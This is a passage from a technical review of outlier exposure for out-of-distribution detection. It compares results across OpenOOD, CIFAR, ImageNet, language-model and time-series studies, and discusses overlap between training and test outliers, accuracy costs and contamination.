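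The study names energy fine-tuning as the strongest method because it treats the reject class as an approximate upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking. But the reject class was trained on the same 1,600 outliers as energy fine-tuning and outlier exposure, so it belongs in the ranking and would come first. The three methods do differ in more than their loss, because the reject class started from the ImageNet weights and the other two from the finished leaf classifier.

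The size of the gains is uncertain for two reasons. The study reports the best configuration found for each method and does not report repeated runs. Its text gives MSP's AUROC on flowers as 58%, while its table gives 41.5%. The two numbers add up to almost 100%, as they would if one calculation had reversed the sign of the score. If 58% is correct, outlier exposure raised AUROC on flowers by about 25 points rather than 41.

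### Summaries and translations

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in language models. In *AP-OOD*, they tested detectors on two models, one that summarizes BBC news articles and one that translates English into French. The detectors use the vectors that each model computes for the pieces of its input text. Most detectors average these vectors, but the AP-OOD detector learns which ones to give more weight.

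Hofmann and colleagues kept the language models fixed and trained the exposed detectors on 10,000 general web texts for summarization and 100,000 sentences from translated web pages for translation. The table pairs each unexposed detector with a related exposed one and gives the average AUROC. Deep SAD is Deep SVDD with an added loss for outliers, and the relative Mahalanobis detector compares an input's distance from the ID data with its distance from the auxiliary outliers.

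| Detector, unexposed → exposed | Summarization | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| AP-OOD → AP-OOD with outliers | 98.9 → 99.9 | 74.8 → 88.3 |
| Deep SVDD → Deep SAD | 91.6 → 99.7 | 69.7 → 86.4 |
| Mahalanobis → relative Mahalanobis | 88.4 → 93.3 | 71.0 → 79.2 |

For summarization, exposure did not change the ranking but reduced AP-OOD's lead over Deep SVDD from 7.3 points to 0.2. As with CIFAR-10, the weaker detector had more room to improve. The relative Mahalanobis detector still scored below AP-OOD without exposure. For translation, Deep SVDD scored slightly below Mahalanobis without exposure and seven points above it with exposure.

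Exposure improved the translation average for every pair, but the results varied widely between datasets. On news texts from 2014, AP-OOD rose from 56.4% to 89.9%. On legal texts, it went from 63.2% to 60.3%, a change within the variation between runs, while Deep SVDD clearly fell from 63.6% to 52.1% and Mahalanobis from 60.5% to 30.1%. Someone who needed to catch legal documents would therefore have been better off without exposure. At 30.1%, the exposed Mahalanobis detector usually rates a legal text as more familiar than an ID text.

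The unexposed version of AP-OOD was not trained on outliers, but Hofmann and colleagues used outliers to choose its settings, by testing how well each candidate detected a held-out part of the auxiliary data. Its 98.9% on summarization therefore does not show how well AP-OOD would perform if its developers had no outliers at all.

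## Overlap between training outliers and test outliers

In OpenOOD v1.5, outlier exposure helped most on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100 and slightly harmed detection on far-OOD data for ImageNet-200. This may be because the auxiliary outliers had much more in common with some test sets than with others. If the auxiliary outliers and a test set have too much in common, the test partly measures how well the detector recognizes things it was trained on.

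### Four kinds of overlap

Auxiliary and test outliers can share images, classes, sources or features.

| What they share | Example | What removing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Images | A CIFAR-100 test photograph that also appears among the auxiliary web pictures | Comparing the pictures themselves, including resized and cropped copies |
| Classes | Different photographs of the same kinds of object, as in the training and test parts of Tiny ImageNet | Class labels for both collections, and a way to match labels that use different words |
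| Source or collection method | Two sets of small pictures from the same web searches | Replacing one of the collections |
| Nearby features | Violins among the auxiliary outliers and cellos among the test outliers | Choosing a network, a distance and a cut-off, then deleting every auxiliary picture that falls within it |

Removing one kind of overlap often leaves the others. Removing duplicate images may still leave other photographs of the same objects, and removing shared classes may still leave images with the same size, framing and compression, which a network can learn to use as cues. Feature similarity is also a matter of degree and depends on the network that computes the features, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

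### 80 Million Tiny Images

The original CIFAR experiments show how hard it is to remove overlap. Their auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of image search results for tens of thousands of English nouns, shrunk to 32×32 pixels. Both CIFAR datasets are subsets of the same collection. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR picture from the auxiliary outliers, but when CIFAR-100 is the test set, the remaining pictures still come from the same searches and were shrunk in the same way. Some of them probably show CIFAR-100 classes too, since a search for "apple" finds many more apples than CIFAR-100 contains.

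The ID data also come from this source. Zhang and colleagues point out that there is very little covariate shift between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 because they have a common origin. When the ID data, auxiliary outliers and test outliers all have the same format, the network can't use format to tell them apart and has to learn from content. A shared source can therefore make training more useful as well as make the test easier.

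Wang and colleagues compared detectors trained either with 300,000 random pictures from Tiny Images or with YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million Flickr photographs. The table gives their AUROC, using the maximum logit as the score, when some classes are known and others serve as test outliers.

| Known classes | Test outliers | No exposure | 300,000 Tiny Images | YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
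| Part of CIFAR-10 | Rest of CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 96.3 | 90.4 |
| Four CIFAR-10 classes | 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 95.6 | 99.3 | 93.5 |
| Four CIFAR-10 classes | 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 91.8 | 98.7 | 89.3 |
| Part of Tiny ImageNet | Rest of Tiny ImageNet | 81.3 | 80.2 | 81.4 |

The pictures from Tiny Images improved detection in all three CIFAR tests, and the Flickr photographs worsened it in all three. Neither set made much difference on Tiny ImageNet, which comes from ImageNet, not Tiny Images, despite its name. We would expect these results if a shared source matters. However, we can't tell from the table whether the pictures helped because they resembled the test outliers or the known classes, since both came from Tiny Images.

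Taking training outliers and test outliers from the same source doesn't guarantee better detection. In the original experiments, exposure to Tiny Images barely helped the CIFAR-100 classifier detect CIFAR-10 pictures, although all three collections have the same origin.

80 Million Tiny Images was withdrawn by its creators in 2020 because of its offensive content. They explained that the pictures were too numerous and too small for people to check reliably by eye. The same problem makes it hard to rule out overlap with a test set.

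Many later experiments use a subset known as 300K Random Images. *Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) treats it as the default choice for outlier exposure and compares several kinds of auxiliary outliers on classifiers trained with only ten synthetic images per class. AUROC was 63.4% without outliers, 66.8% with random noise, 66.3% with house numbers and 70.1% with 300K Random Images. Noise gave about half of the gain from 300K Random Images, which suggests that some of the benefit doesn't depend on realistic or similar outliers. However, the subset still shares its source with CIFAR.

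### Shared classes in OpenOOD

In the first release of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues used the whole training set of Tiny ImageNet as auxiliary outliers for both CIFAR datasets. Tiny ImageNet was also one of the two near-OOD test sets, so detectors trained on the same classes they later had to flag as unknown. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the first release, acknowledged the mistake and wrote that it had "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem".

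This mistake should inflate the scores of exposed detectors, yet Yang and colleagues concluded that extra data seemed unnecessary, or at least needed further study. The table gives some of their AUROC figures.

| Method | Trains on outliers | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | no | 86.9 | 89.6 | 80.1 | 77.6 |
| KNN | no | 90.5 | 92.8 | 79.9 | 82.2 |
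| Outlier exposure | yes | 76.4 | 75.2 | 63.7 | 71.0 |
| MCD | yes | 25.7 | 25.4 | 49.7 | 33.8 |
| UDG | yes | 91.9 | 93.4 | 75.8 | 67.7 |

They based the conclusion on comparing UDG, the best exposed method, with KNN, and wrote that UDG was ahead only on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10. In their table it is also ahead by 0.6 points on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, but they ran each method only once, so such a small lead could be chance.

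The low scores probably result from a different overlap, between the auxiliary outliers and the ID data. Yang and colleagues mention that the extra data were "not purely OOD". They removed 1,207 of the 10,000 Tiny ImageNet test images for showing CIFAR-10 classes and 2,502 for showing CIFAR-100 classes, but they used the entire training set. If the training set's contents are similar, about 12% of the supposed outliers for CIFAR-10 and 25% for CIFAR-100 showed known classes.

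Outlier exposure then taught the classifier to recognize some trucks and to be maximally uncertain about others. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 51.4%, compared with 77.1% for the ordinary classifier. UDG, which tries to filter out such images by clustering, was the only one of the three exposed methods with reasonable results.

MCD's scores need another explanation, because its classification accuracy was a normal 77.8%. An AUROC of 25% means the detector separated many outliers from ID images but ranked them the wrong way round. A reversed sign in the code would have this effect, though the results alone can't confirm that this was the cause.

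For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues built TIN-597, the auxiliary dataset of 597 ImageNet-1K classes described in the previous section. They used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, to find and leave out classes related to CIFAR. The auxiliary data therefore excludes both the known classes and the classes of the CIFAR dataset that serves as a test set.

With TIN-597, outlier exposure reached 88.3% on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, up from 63.7% in the first release, while MSP stayed at about 80%. Removing the classes shared with the test outliers should, if anything, have made detection harder, so the improvement probably comes from keeping known classes out of the auxiliary data or from other changes between the releases.

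Even so, Zhang and colleagues attribute outlier exposure's lead on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100 to the similarity between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet. The two share no classes, but both come from ImageNet, which has many closely related classes. The near-OOD score is also an average over Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so it can be high even if detection is weak on CIFAR-10, which doesn't come from ImageNet. A detector that scored 100% on Tiny ImageNet and only 76.6% on CIFAR-10 would average 88.3%.

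Unexposed methods can also benefit from a shared source. In the CIFAR benchmarks, the validation outliers used to choose settings and training checkpoints are 1,000 images from 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes. Tuning on these images gives a method some help on the Tiny ImageNet test, even if the method never trained on outliers.

### Outlier exposure on larger photographs

Wang and colleagues then tested outlier exposure on larger photographs, using ResNet-50 networks and the maximum logit. Their auxiliary outliers were either scene photographs from Places or pictures from YFCC15M. The overall AUROC was 82.71% without exposure, 78.88% with Places and 71.51% with YFCC15M.

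The published averages for the two exposed networks do not match the individual scores, which average 79.06% for Places and 73.97% for YFCC15M. The ranking stays the same, but the drop with YFCC15M is about nine points instead of eleven. In the table below, each figure for new classes or types is the average of the scores on an easy and a hard test set.

| ID data | Test images | No exposure | Places | YFCC15M |
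|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | New ImageNet classes | 77.7 | 79.0 | 76.0 |
| ImageNet-1K | Corrupted photographs of known classes | 67.9 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | Artistic renditions of known classes | 86.7 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Birds | New species | 83.8 | 76.5 | 72.7 |
| Cars | New types | 88.1 | 84.9 | 77.7 |
| Aircraft | New types | 86.6 | 83.8 | 70.4 |

Exposure improved only one result in the table, the detection of new ImageNet classes with Places as auxiliary outliers. The lower scores on corrupted photographs and renditions are not clearly a fault, because these are covariate shifts, which many users would want the detector to accept. Even without those two rows, exposure lowered the average from 84.1% to 81.0% with Places and to 74.2% with YFCC15M.

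Wang and colleagues argue that the auxiliary outliers were too unlike the test outliers. To measure this, they computed the average distance from each test outlier to its K nearest auxiliary outliers:

D = [1/(NK)] Σᵢ Σₖ d(zᵢ, aᵢₖ)

Here N is the number of test outliers, zᵢ is the feature vector of test outlier i, and aᵢₖ is the k-th nearest auxiliary feature vector to it. All vectors have length one, and d is the distance between two of them. Suppose there are two test outliers and K = 2. If the distances are 0.2 and 0.4 for one outlier and 0.6 and 0.8 for the other, D is 2.0/4 = 0.5. For a given network, adding auxiliary pictures can lower D but not raise it, so a large collection tends to look closer to the test outliers than a small one.

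They also used maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares two collections as wholes rather than picture by picture. With both measures, detection got worse as the distance grew, on small and large images.

A further test looked up the nearest neighbours of individual test images among the ID and auxiliary data. The neighbours were auxiliary outliers for small images such as textures and scenes, but not consistently for larger images. The networks in this test had already been trained with outlier exposure, so a test outlier's closeness to the auxiliary outliers could be a result of good detection rather than its cause. The large test sets also included corrupted and redrawn images of known classes, which should have ID images as neighbours.

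### Whether distance causes the loss

A correlation across test sets can't show whether a detector does worse because the test outliers are far from the training outliers or because they are hard to detect. New bird species are hard for any detector to tell from known ones, and they may also be far from training outliers made up of random scenes. A fairer test keeps the test set fixed, changes the training outliers and measures how much performance changes relative to the same detector trained without outliers.

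The smaller experiments by Wang and colleagues allow such a comparison. The table gives AUROC with the maximum logit, and "300K" stands for the random pictures from Tiny Images.

| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, no exposure | CIFAR-10, 300K | CIFAR-10, YFCC15M | CIFAR-100, no exposure | CIFAR-100, 300K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 94.5 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.3 |
| Textures | 91.5 | 98.8 | 99.5 | 79.3 | 88.4 |
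| Places365 | 91.6 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| LSUN, cropped | 96.9 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 77.8 | 72.5 |
| LSUN, resized | 96.1 | 98.5 | 94.5 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| iSUN | 95.5 | 98.6 | 94.6 | 81.1 | 75.2 |

The choice of auxiliary outliers matters. For CIFAR-10, YFCC15M gave the best results on textures and Places365 but did worse than no outlier exposure on resized LSUN and iSUN. This only partly supports the distance explanation, because Wang and colleagues name textures and Places365 as examples of test sets that overlap well with the 300,000 pictures, yet YFCC15M did better than those pictures on both.

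Distance alone does less to explain the CIFAR-100 results. The auxiliary and test pictures were the same as for CIFAR-10, but exposure now lowered AUROC by five to eight points on the LSUN sets and iSUN. The two networks compute different features, so the measured distances may also differ. Even so, the effect of exposure evidently depends on the ID data and not just on how similar the two sets of outliers are.

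A shared source did not help in another of their tests. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds from Places. On its easier half, the bird classifier had an AUROC of 79.3% after training with Places pictures, 79.7% with YFCC15M and 81.9% without outlier exposure.

The results of Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that close resemblance isn't necessary. For the film review classifier, they replaced Wikipedia sentences with text from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, and the average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 90.1%. In early experiments with handwritten digits as ID data, exposure to web photographs raised AUPR from 94.2% to 97.0%.

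Auxiliary outliers that belong to known classes could explain part of the loss on larger images. YFCC15M comes from Flickr, where users post many photographs of birds, cars and aircraft. Unless someone filtered these out, training with YFCC15M would have made the classifiers less confident about the classes they were trained to recognise, as happened in the first release of OpenOOD. Places contains scenes, so it should have fewer clear pictures of birds, cars and aircraft, and the losses with it were smaller.

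Distance probably matters, but these experiments don't show how much of the loss it causes. A better experiment would use auxiliary sets of equal size that contain no known classes, resemble the ID data equally well and differ only in their distance from the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues leave for future work the related question of whether outliers farther from the test distribution can still help.

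### Taking outliers from the opposite group

*Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for data such as heart recordings and motion signals. It uses 158 datasets from two public archives, UCR for single signals and UEA for several signals recorded together. Each dataset in turn supplies the ID data, and the others in its archive are outliers. Outlier datasets of the same type as the ID data count as near-OOD, and the rest as far-OOD.

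The auxiliary outliers always come from the opposite group to the test outliers, so the detector never trains on the type of shift it will face in the test. If the ID data are heart recordings and the test outliers are other heart recordings, the detector may train only on other types of data, such as audio and motion. If the test outliers are audio and motion data, it may train only on other heart recordings.

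Lunardi and colleagues justify the rule partly by stating, incorrectly, that the original version of outlier exposure permits overlap between auxiliary and test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues defined the auxiliary dataset as "entirely disjoint from test-time data". After they removed CIFAR pictures, the auxiliary and test outliers still came from the same source in some tests, but the method as they defined it does not allow the two sets to share data.

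The table gives the share of outliers that the new detector, HyperTF, missed when it accepted 95% of ID data. HyperTF trains on outliers with a contrastive loss instead of the uniform loss, pushing their features away from those of the ID data.

| Archive | Test outliers | Auxiliary outliers | Without exposure | With exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR | near-OOD | far-OOD | 12.9 | 12.6 |
| UCR | far-OOD | near-OOD | 2.1 | 1.9 |
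| UEA | near-OOD | far-OOD | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| UEA | far-OOD | near-OOD | 3.3 | 4.2 |

The gains are small, and exposure made one of the four results worse. That result worsened because of a mixed group of less common signal types, where the share of missed outliers rose from 1.3% to 5.6%. The five larger groups all improved slightly. When Lunardi and colleagues added blends of ID data and outliers, as in MixOE, the overall share fell to 3.0%, which suggests that the near-OOD outliers were not varied enough on their own.

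Under this rule, MSP missed more near-OOD outliers with ordinary outlier exposure than without it: 72.6% versus 67.0% in UCR, and 76.1% versus 62.5% in UEA. MSP's AUROC on this data was only about 55% even before exposure, so the result may have as much to do with MSP itself as with the auxiliary outliers.

The rule has some practical drawbacks. The near-OOD pool is usually smaller than the far-OOD pool, so the two tests differ in the amount of auxiliary data as well as its similarity. Each ID dataset also needs two exposed detectors, one for each test group, whereas a deployed system must handle both kinds of outlier with one detector.

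The rule also doesn't prevent overlap between the test outliers and the ID data. The UCR archive has two versions of a freezer dataset, one with 150 training examples and one with 28. Both have the same type, so each counts as near-OOD for the other under the protocol, although there is no good reason for a detector to distinguish them.

### Outliers that developers can anticipate

The opposite-group rule suits a test of how a detector handles an entirely new kind of outlier. But a hospital that monitors heart signals could easily collect other heart recordings before it installs a detector, and forbidding this would be odd. A reasonable standard lets auxiliary outliers resemble the test outliers as closely as the detector's owners could have arranged before deployment.

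Engineers building a camera system to sort apples on a conveyor belt might expect leaves, stones and pears to turn up, so they photograph some on the same belt and use the images as auxiliary outliers. A test on new photographs of leaves, stones and pears then shares classes, source and features with the training data. It measures what the engineers need to know, which is how well the detector flags the objects they expect. It gives little evidence of whether the detector would flag an unexpected object, such as a glove. To estimate that, they would have to leave some kinds of object out of training and test on those.

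Even when engineers can anticipate every kind of outlier, the test needs images that weren't used in training. A detector can memorize individual pictures, and the engineers will never see exactly the same photograph of a leaf again.

In the hospital example from Țifrea and colleagues, the overlap is deliberate, because the detector trains on the week's X-rays to find more cases of a new disease. The results for their method, ERD, show how much this information can help. With half the classes of CIFAR-100 as ID data and the other half as outliers, ERD had an AUROC of 81%, compared with 74% for outlier exposure and 78% for an ordinary ensemble. With half the digits in the house number dataset as outliers, ERD had 95%, outlier exposure 85% and the ensemble 92%. These scores are relevant to a hospital that wants to track an outbreak.

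Similarity is harder to judge for a general benchmark, because some of it is unavoidable. Auxiliary outliers tend to be more useful when they are close to the ID data, and near-OOD test sets are close to the ID data by design. For any proper distance between distributions, such as the Wasserstein distance,

distance(auxiliary, test) ≤ distance(auxiliary, ID) + distance(ID, test)

If the auxiliary outliers are 2 units from the ID data and the test outliers are 3 units away from it, the two sets of outliers can be at most 5 units apart. A rule against any feature similarity between the two sets would therefore exclude many of the most useful auxiliary outliers.

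How developers arrived at the similarity matters more. They can choose outliers close to the ID data without knowing anything about the test. If they choose a collection because it resembles the test set, they use information they would lack in practice, unless they can anticipate the outliers there in the same way.

By this standard, TIN-597 is a defensible choice of auxiliary data. ImageNet is an obvious source of varied photographs of objects, and Zhang and colleagues used their knowledge of the test classes only to exclude them. But a high score on Tiny ImageNet after training on TIN-597 is still mainly evidence that the detector can recognize new classes as outliers when they come from the same source as its training outliers.

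## What outlier exposure costs the classifier

Outlier exposure can make a classifier worse at its original task, even when the auxiliary outliers are well chosen. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 measures this, because both depend only on how the unfamiliarity scores of ID images compare with those of outliers. A classifier could therefore mistake every cat for a truck and still have a perfect AUROC.

UDG, the method that sorts unlabelled images into clusters, had a better AUROC than plain MSP on CIFAR-10 in the OpenOOD v1.5 tests by Zhang and colleagues. It scored 89.9% against 88.0% on near-OOD data, and 94.1% against 90.7% on far-OOD data. But it misclassified 7.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, while the standard classifier misclassified 4.9%.

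Standard tests can also miss a second drawback, which is that the detector may reject ID images that look different from the training images, such as blurred photographs of dogs. The ID images in these tests usually come from the same collection as the training data, so rejecting every blurred dog may not lower the detector's score.

### Why uncertainty can lead to mistakes

In theory, the uniform loss shouldn't change which class the classifier picks. The ideal solution derived earlier mixes the true class probabilities with the uniform distribution. This adds the same amount to every class's probability, so the most likely class remains the most likely.

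But outlier exposure shrinks the top class's lead. Suppose an image shows a truck with probability 0.9 and the other nine classes share the rest equally. Without outliers, the ideal truck logit is 4.4 above the others. Where auxiliary outliers are ten times as dense as ID data and λ is 0.5, the ideal gap is only 1.0. A real network makes errors in its logits, and when the gap is smaller, a smaller error can change the predicted class.

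Wan and colleagues prove that a gradient step on the uniform loss shrinks the differences between an outlier's logits, an effect they call over-softening. ID images pass through the same weights, so the top logit may also lose some of its lead on unusual ID images that share features with the outliers. The proof doesn't cover this effect on ID images, which needs to be tested experimentally.

### Accuracy on ordinary photographs

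The table gives classification accuracy in OpenOOD v1.5, averaged over three runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.06 | 77.25 | 86.37 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.63 | 76.84 | 85.82 |
| MCD | 94.95 | 75.83 | 86.12 |
| MixOE | 94.55 | 75.13 | 85.71 |
| UDG | 92.36 | 71.54 | 68.11 |

Outlier exposure lowered classification accuracy by about half a percentage point on each dataset. On the CIFAR sets, the drop was no larger than roughly the variation between runs. The drop on ImageNet-200 is more likely to be real, because accuracy varied less between runs there. UDG lowered accuracy by 2.7 and 5.7 points on the CIFAR sets and by 18.3 points on ImageNet-200.

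Some training methods that use no outliers lower classification accuracy more than outlier exposure does. On CIFAR-100, G-ODIN had a better far-OOD AUROC than outlier exposure but lowered accuracy to 74.5%. CSI lowered it to 61.6%. The post-hoc methods left accuracy unchanged.

Wang and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy from exposure on CIFAR-10, from 95.5% to 94.2%. But when they trained classifiers on only four of the ten classes, exposure raised accuracy from 96.6% to 98.3% in one test and from 96.8% to 97.9% in another. Outliers can evidently help a classifier learn better features, at least when it has few classes to learn from.

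The effect on accuracy also depends on whether the classifier is fine-tuned with outliers or trained with them from scratch. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards In-Distribution Compatible Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared the two on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary classifier had an accuracy of 95.1%. With outlier exposure, accuracy was 95.2% after fine-tuning and 94.9% after training from scratch. The classifier trained from scratch detected outliers better, with an average FPR95 of 4.0% against 7.1%. With the energy loss, the accuracy gap was wider, at 95.9% after fine-tuning and 94.1% after training from scratch.

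### Altered photographs of known classes

The losses can be much larger when the photographs differ from the training data. An experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, one normally and one with outlier exposure. The exposed network used TIN-597 as auxiliary outliers and a weight of λ = 0.5. The researchers averaged three runs of each and measured accuracy on three sets of images with known classes:

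- STL-10, without its monkey class, which CIFAR-10 lacks
- CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10
- CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog

Exposure lowered accuracy "by over 10%" across these datasets. The paper doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative drop, and it gives the accuracies only in a chart. If accuracy started at 75%, a drop of ten points would leave 65%, and a relative drop of 10% would leave 67.5%. Either would be far more than the 0.4 points that Zhang and colleagues found on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with nearly the same setup.

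Yet exposure improved detection on most of the six sets of test outliers, with MNIST the exception. Someone who saw only those results would probably choose the exposed network.

The choice of auxiliary outliers may explain part of the accuracy loss. STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as do the auxiliary outliers in TIN-597. The network may have learned to be uncertain about anything that looks like a shrunken ImageNet picture, even if it shows a CIFAR-10 class such as a truck. This wouldn't explain a loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose pictures come from CIFAR-10. Repeating the experiment with auxiliary outliers from another source would help separate the effect of their source from that of outlier exposure itself.

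How much such losses matter depends on what the system should do with altered images. The researchers argue that many users want a classifier to cope with noisy photographs or scans from another hospital, not just flag them. By contrast, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changes leave an image the model should not try to classify, and that rejecting it is then the best response. For example, a photograph can be so blurred that nobody can tell whether it shows a cat or a dog, though its label is still "dog".

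Both positions are reasonable for different images, since alterations range from harmless to severe. It is useful to reject an image that is too altered to classify, but a false alarm to reject one that is only slightly noisy. A wrong label does far less harm if the detector flags the image.

Unexposed detectors also raise many such false alarms. Zhang and colleagues tested this with full-spectrum detection, which adds corrupted, redrawn and newly collected photographs of known classes to the ID test set. On ImageNet-1K, MSP's AUROC for near-OOD data fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. They didn't test any exposed detectors on this dataset, so the result doesn't show whether exposure makes the problem worse.

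In the large-scale experiments by Wang and colleagues, outlier exposure made corrupted ImageNet photographs harder to tell from clean ones, so we can't assume that an exposed network flags the corrupted images it misclassifies.

### Outlier-aware accuracy

Wang and colleagues propose outlier-aware accuracy (OAA), which covers both the label and the decision to reject. OAA is the share of all test images that the system handles correctly at a given threshold. The system is correct when it accepts an image and predicts the right class, or when it rejects an image from the shifted test data that the classifier would have labelled wrongly.

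Suppose a test has 100 images, half of them corrupted. The system accepts 60 and labels 52 of those correctly. It rejects the other 40, of which 25 are corrupted images it would have mislabelled and 15 are images it would have labelled correctly. OAA is (52 + 25)/100, or 77%. The system loses credit for the eight wrong answers and the 15 needless rejections.

They then averaged OAA over many thresholds. With MSP as the scoring rule, the average was 0.661 for ordinary training and 0.623 for outlier exposure with YFCC15M, the collection of Flickr photographs. Exposure lowered the average with all five scoring rules they tried, by 0.038 to 0.072. This suggests exposure reduced the number of useful decisions as well as the detection score. But YFCC15M was the worse of their two auxiliary datasets for detection, and it may contain images from known classes, so another collection might have lowered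 OAA less.

Averaging OAA across thresholds can score a less accurate classifier above a perfect one. A perfect classifier has no errors to reject, so its OAA is the share of altered photographs it accepts. If the thresholds are evenly spaced from accepting everything to rejecting everything, its average is 0.5. A classifier that gets half the photographs wrong, but always rates those as less familiar than the others, averages 0.75. OAA at one realistic threshold is therefore more informative than the average, especially when two classifiers differ in accuracy.

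### Known classes hidden among the outliers

Auxiliary data are contaminated if they include ID examples, which the uniform loss then trains the network to treat as unfamiliar.

A little contamination should do limited harm. If a share c of the auxiliary data comes from the ID distribution, the ideal r(x) for an image unlike any true outlier falls from 1 to 1/(1 + λc). With λ = 0.5, ten classes and half the auxiliary data contaminated, the ideal confidence for such an image falls from 0.9 to 0.74 if its class has a true probability of 0.9. True outliers far from the ID data still get 0.10, so an ideal network could easily separate them from that image.

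Real networks do worse, partly because hidden ID images have a large uniform loss. For a picture of a truck, a confident classifier might assign 99.91% probability to the truck class and 0.01% to each of the other nine. The picture's uniform loss is then 8.3, twice that of the guitar picture in the earlier example.

Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, use this difference to reduce the influence of hidden ID images. The uniform loss averages −log p over the classes, and −log p equals the infinite sum

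(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

Their method, TaylorOE, keeps only the first t terms. (The formula in the paper has factorials in the denominators, but that series would not add up to −log p.) Cutting off the sum multiplies the upward pull on each class's logit by 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. With t = 300, a class with a probability of 1% keeps 95% of its pull, and a class with 0.01% keeps only 3%, so the guitar picture still has nearly its full effect on training, while the hidden truck has very little.

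To test the method, they mixed half of the CIFAR training images into the 300K Random Images dataset in different proportions. They fine-tuned a trained classifier for 50 epochs, scored images by energy, and averaged the results of five runs. The table gives the average AUROC over six test sets. Without exposure, the average was 91.8% for CIFAR-10 and 79.5% for CIFAR-100.

| ID share of auxiliary data | CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | CIFAR-10, TaylorOE | CIFAR-100, outlier exposure | CIFAR-100, WOODS | CIFAR-100, TaylorOE |
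|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 91.6 |
| 10% | 98.8 | 98.9 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.6 |
| 25% | 98.7 | 98.8 | 88.0 | 90.5 | 91.6 |
| 50% | 98.3 | 98.7 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| 90% | 95.6 | 98.1 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
| 95% | 92.2 | 97.5 | 71.9 | 83.5 | 84.6 |

Ordinary outlier exposure tolerated moderate contamination, but at 90% contamination it did worse than no exposure on CIFAR-100. TaylorOE outperformed the unexposed detector throughout. Some of the decline may come from a shortage of true outliers rather than from the hidden ID images. Each training step used 128 auxiliary images, so at 95% contamination only about six were true outliers. A control with six outliers per step and no hidden ID images would show how much the shortage matters.

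These results suggest that contamination may not fully explain the low scores in the first release of OpenOOD, where perhaps 25% of the auxiliary data for CIFAR-100 contained known classes. In the table, the same level of contamination lowered AUROC by only two points, but Fukuda and Aizawa started from a trained classifier and used a low learning rate, which may have protected it. They don't report classification accuracy, which fell sharply in the OpenOOD tests, so it is unclear whether TaylorOE prevents such a loss.

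TaylorOE also needs tuning. The best t depended on the amount of contamination and the number of classes. Fukuda and Aizawa chose t by FPR95 on validation data, but calculating FPR95 requires knowing which images are outliers, and a contaminated collection lacks that information.

### Reducing the costs

Wu and colleagues trace the drop in ordinary accuracy to three causes. First, the uniform loss raises the logits of unlikely classes on an outlier, although none of those classes is correct. Second, a logit measures which side of a boundary an image's features lie on, so an outlier far from every known example can still get a high logit. Third, the uniform loss pulls outlier features into the space between classes, where they can mix with ID features.

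Their method, ICE, replaces the last layer with distances to a learned centre for each class. Training pulls ID features towards their own class's centre and pushes outliers away from the nearest centre. The outlier term has the same form as the hypersphere loss described earlier, but with many centres.

| ID data | Training from scratch | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 94.9 | 99.0 | 4.0 |
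| CIFAR-10 | ICE | 96.4 | 99.2 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 75.8 | 90.5 | 31.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ICE | 77.7 | 90.9 | 35.0 |

ICE was more accurate than even the ordinary classifiers, which scored 95.1% and 76.0%. It detected out-of-distribution inputs about as well as outlier exposure did, although its FPR95 was worse on CIFAR-100. The auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR datasets, and this overlap may have helped the network learn useful features. Wu and colleagues didn't test accuracy on altered photographs, where the largest losses occur.

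Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) address that problem in *The Best of Both Worlds*. They found that leading detectors could lose much of their classification accuracy under even minor noise, and they explain theoretically why detection and robustness conflict. Their method separates different kinds of uncertainty during training, so that learning to detect new classes need not make the network less robust. They report leading detection results with no loss of accuracy under covariate shift.

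Training on altered copies of ID images may also help. In the full-spectrum tests on ImageNet-1K, one such method, AugMix, raised accuracy from 54.4% to 57.5% and MSP's AUROC on near-OOD data from 60.8% to 63.1%. Zhang and colleagues did not combine it with outlier exposure.

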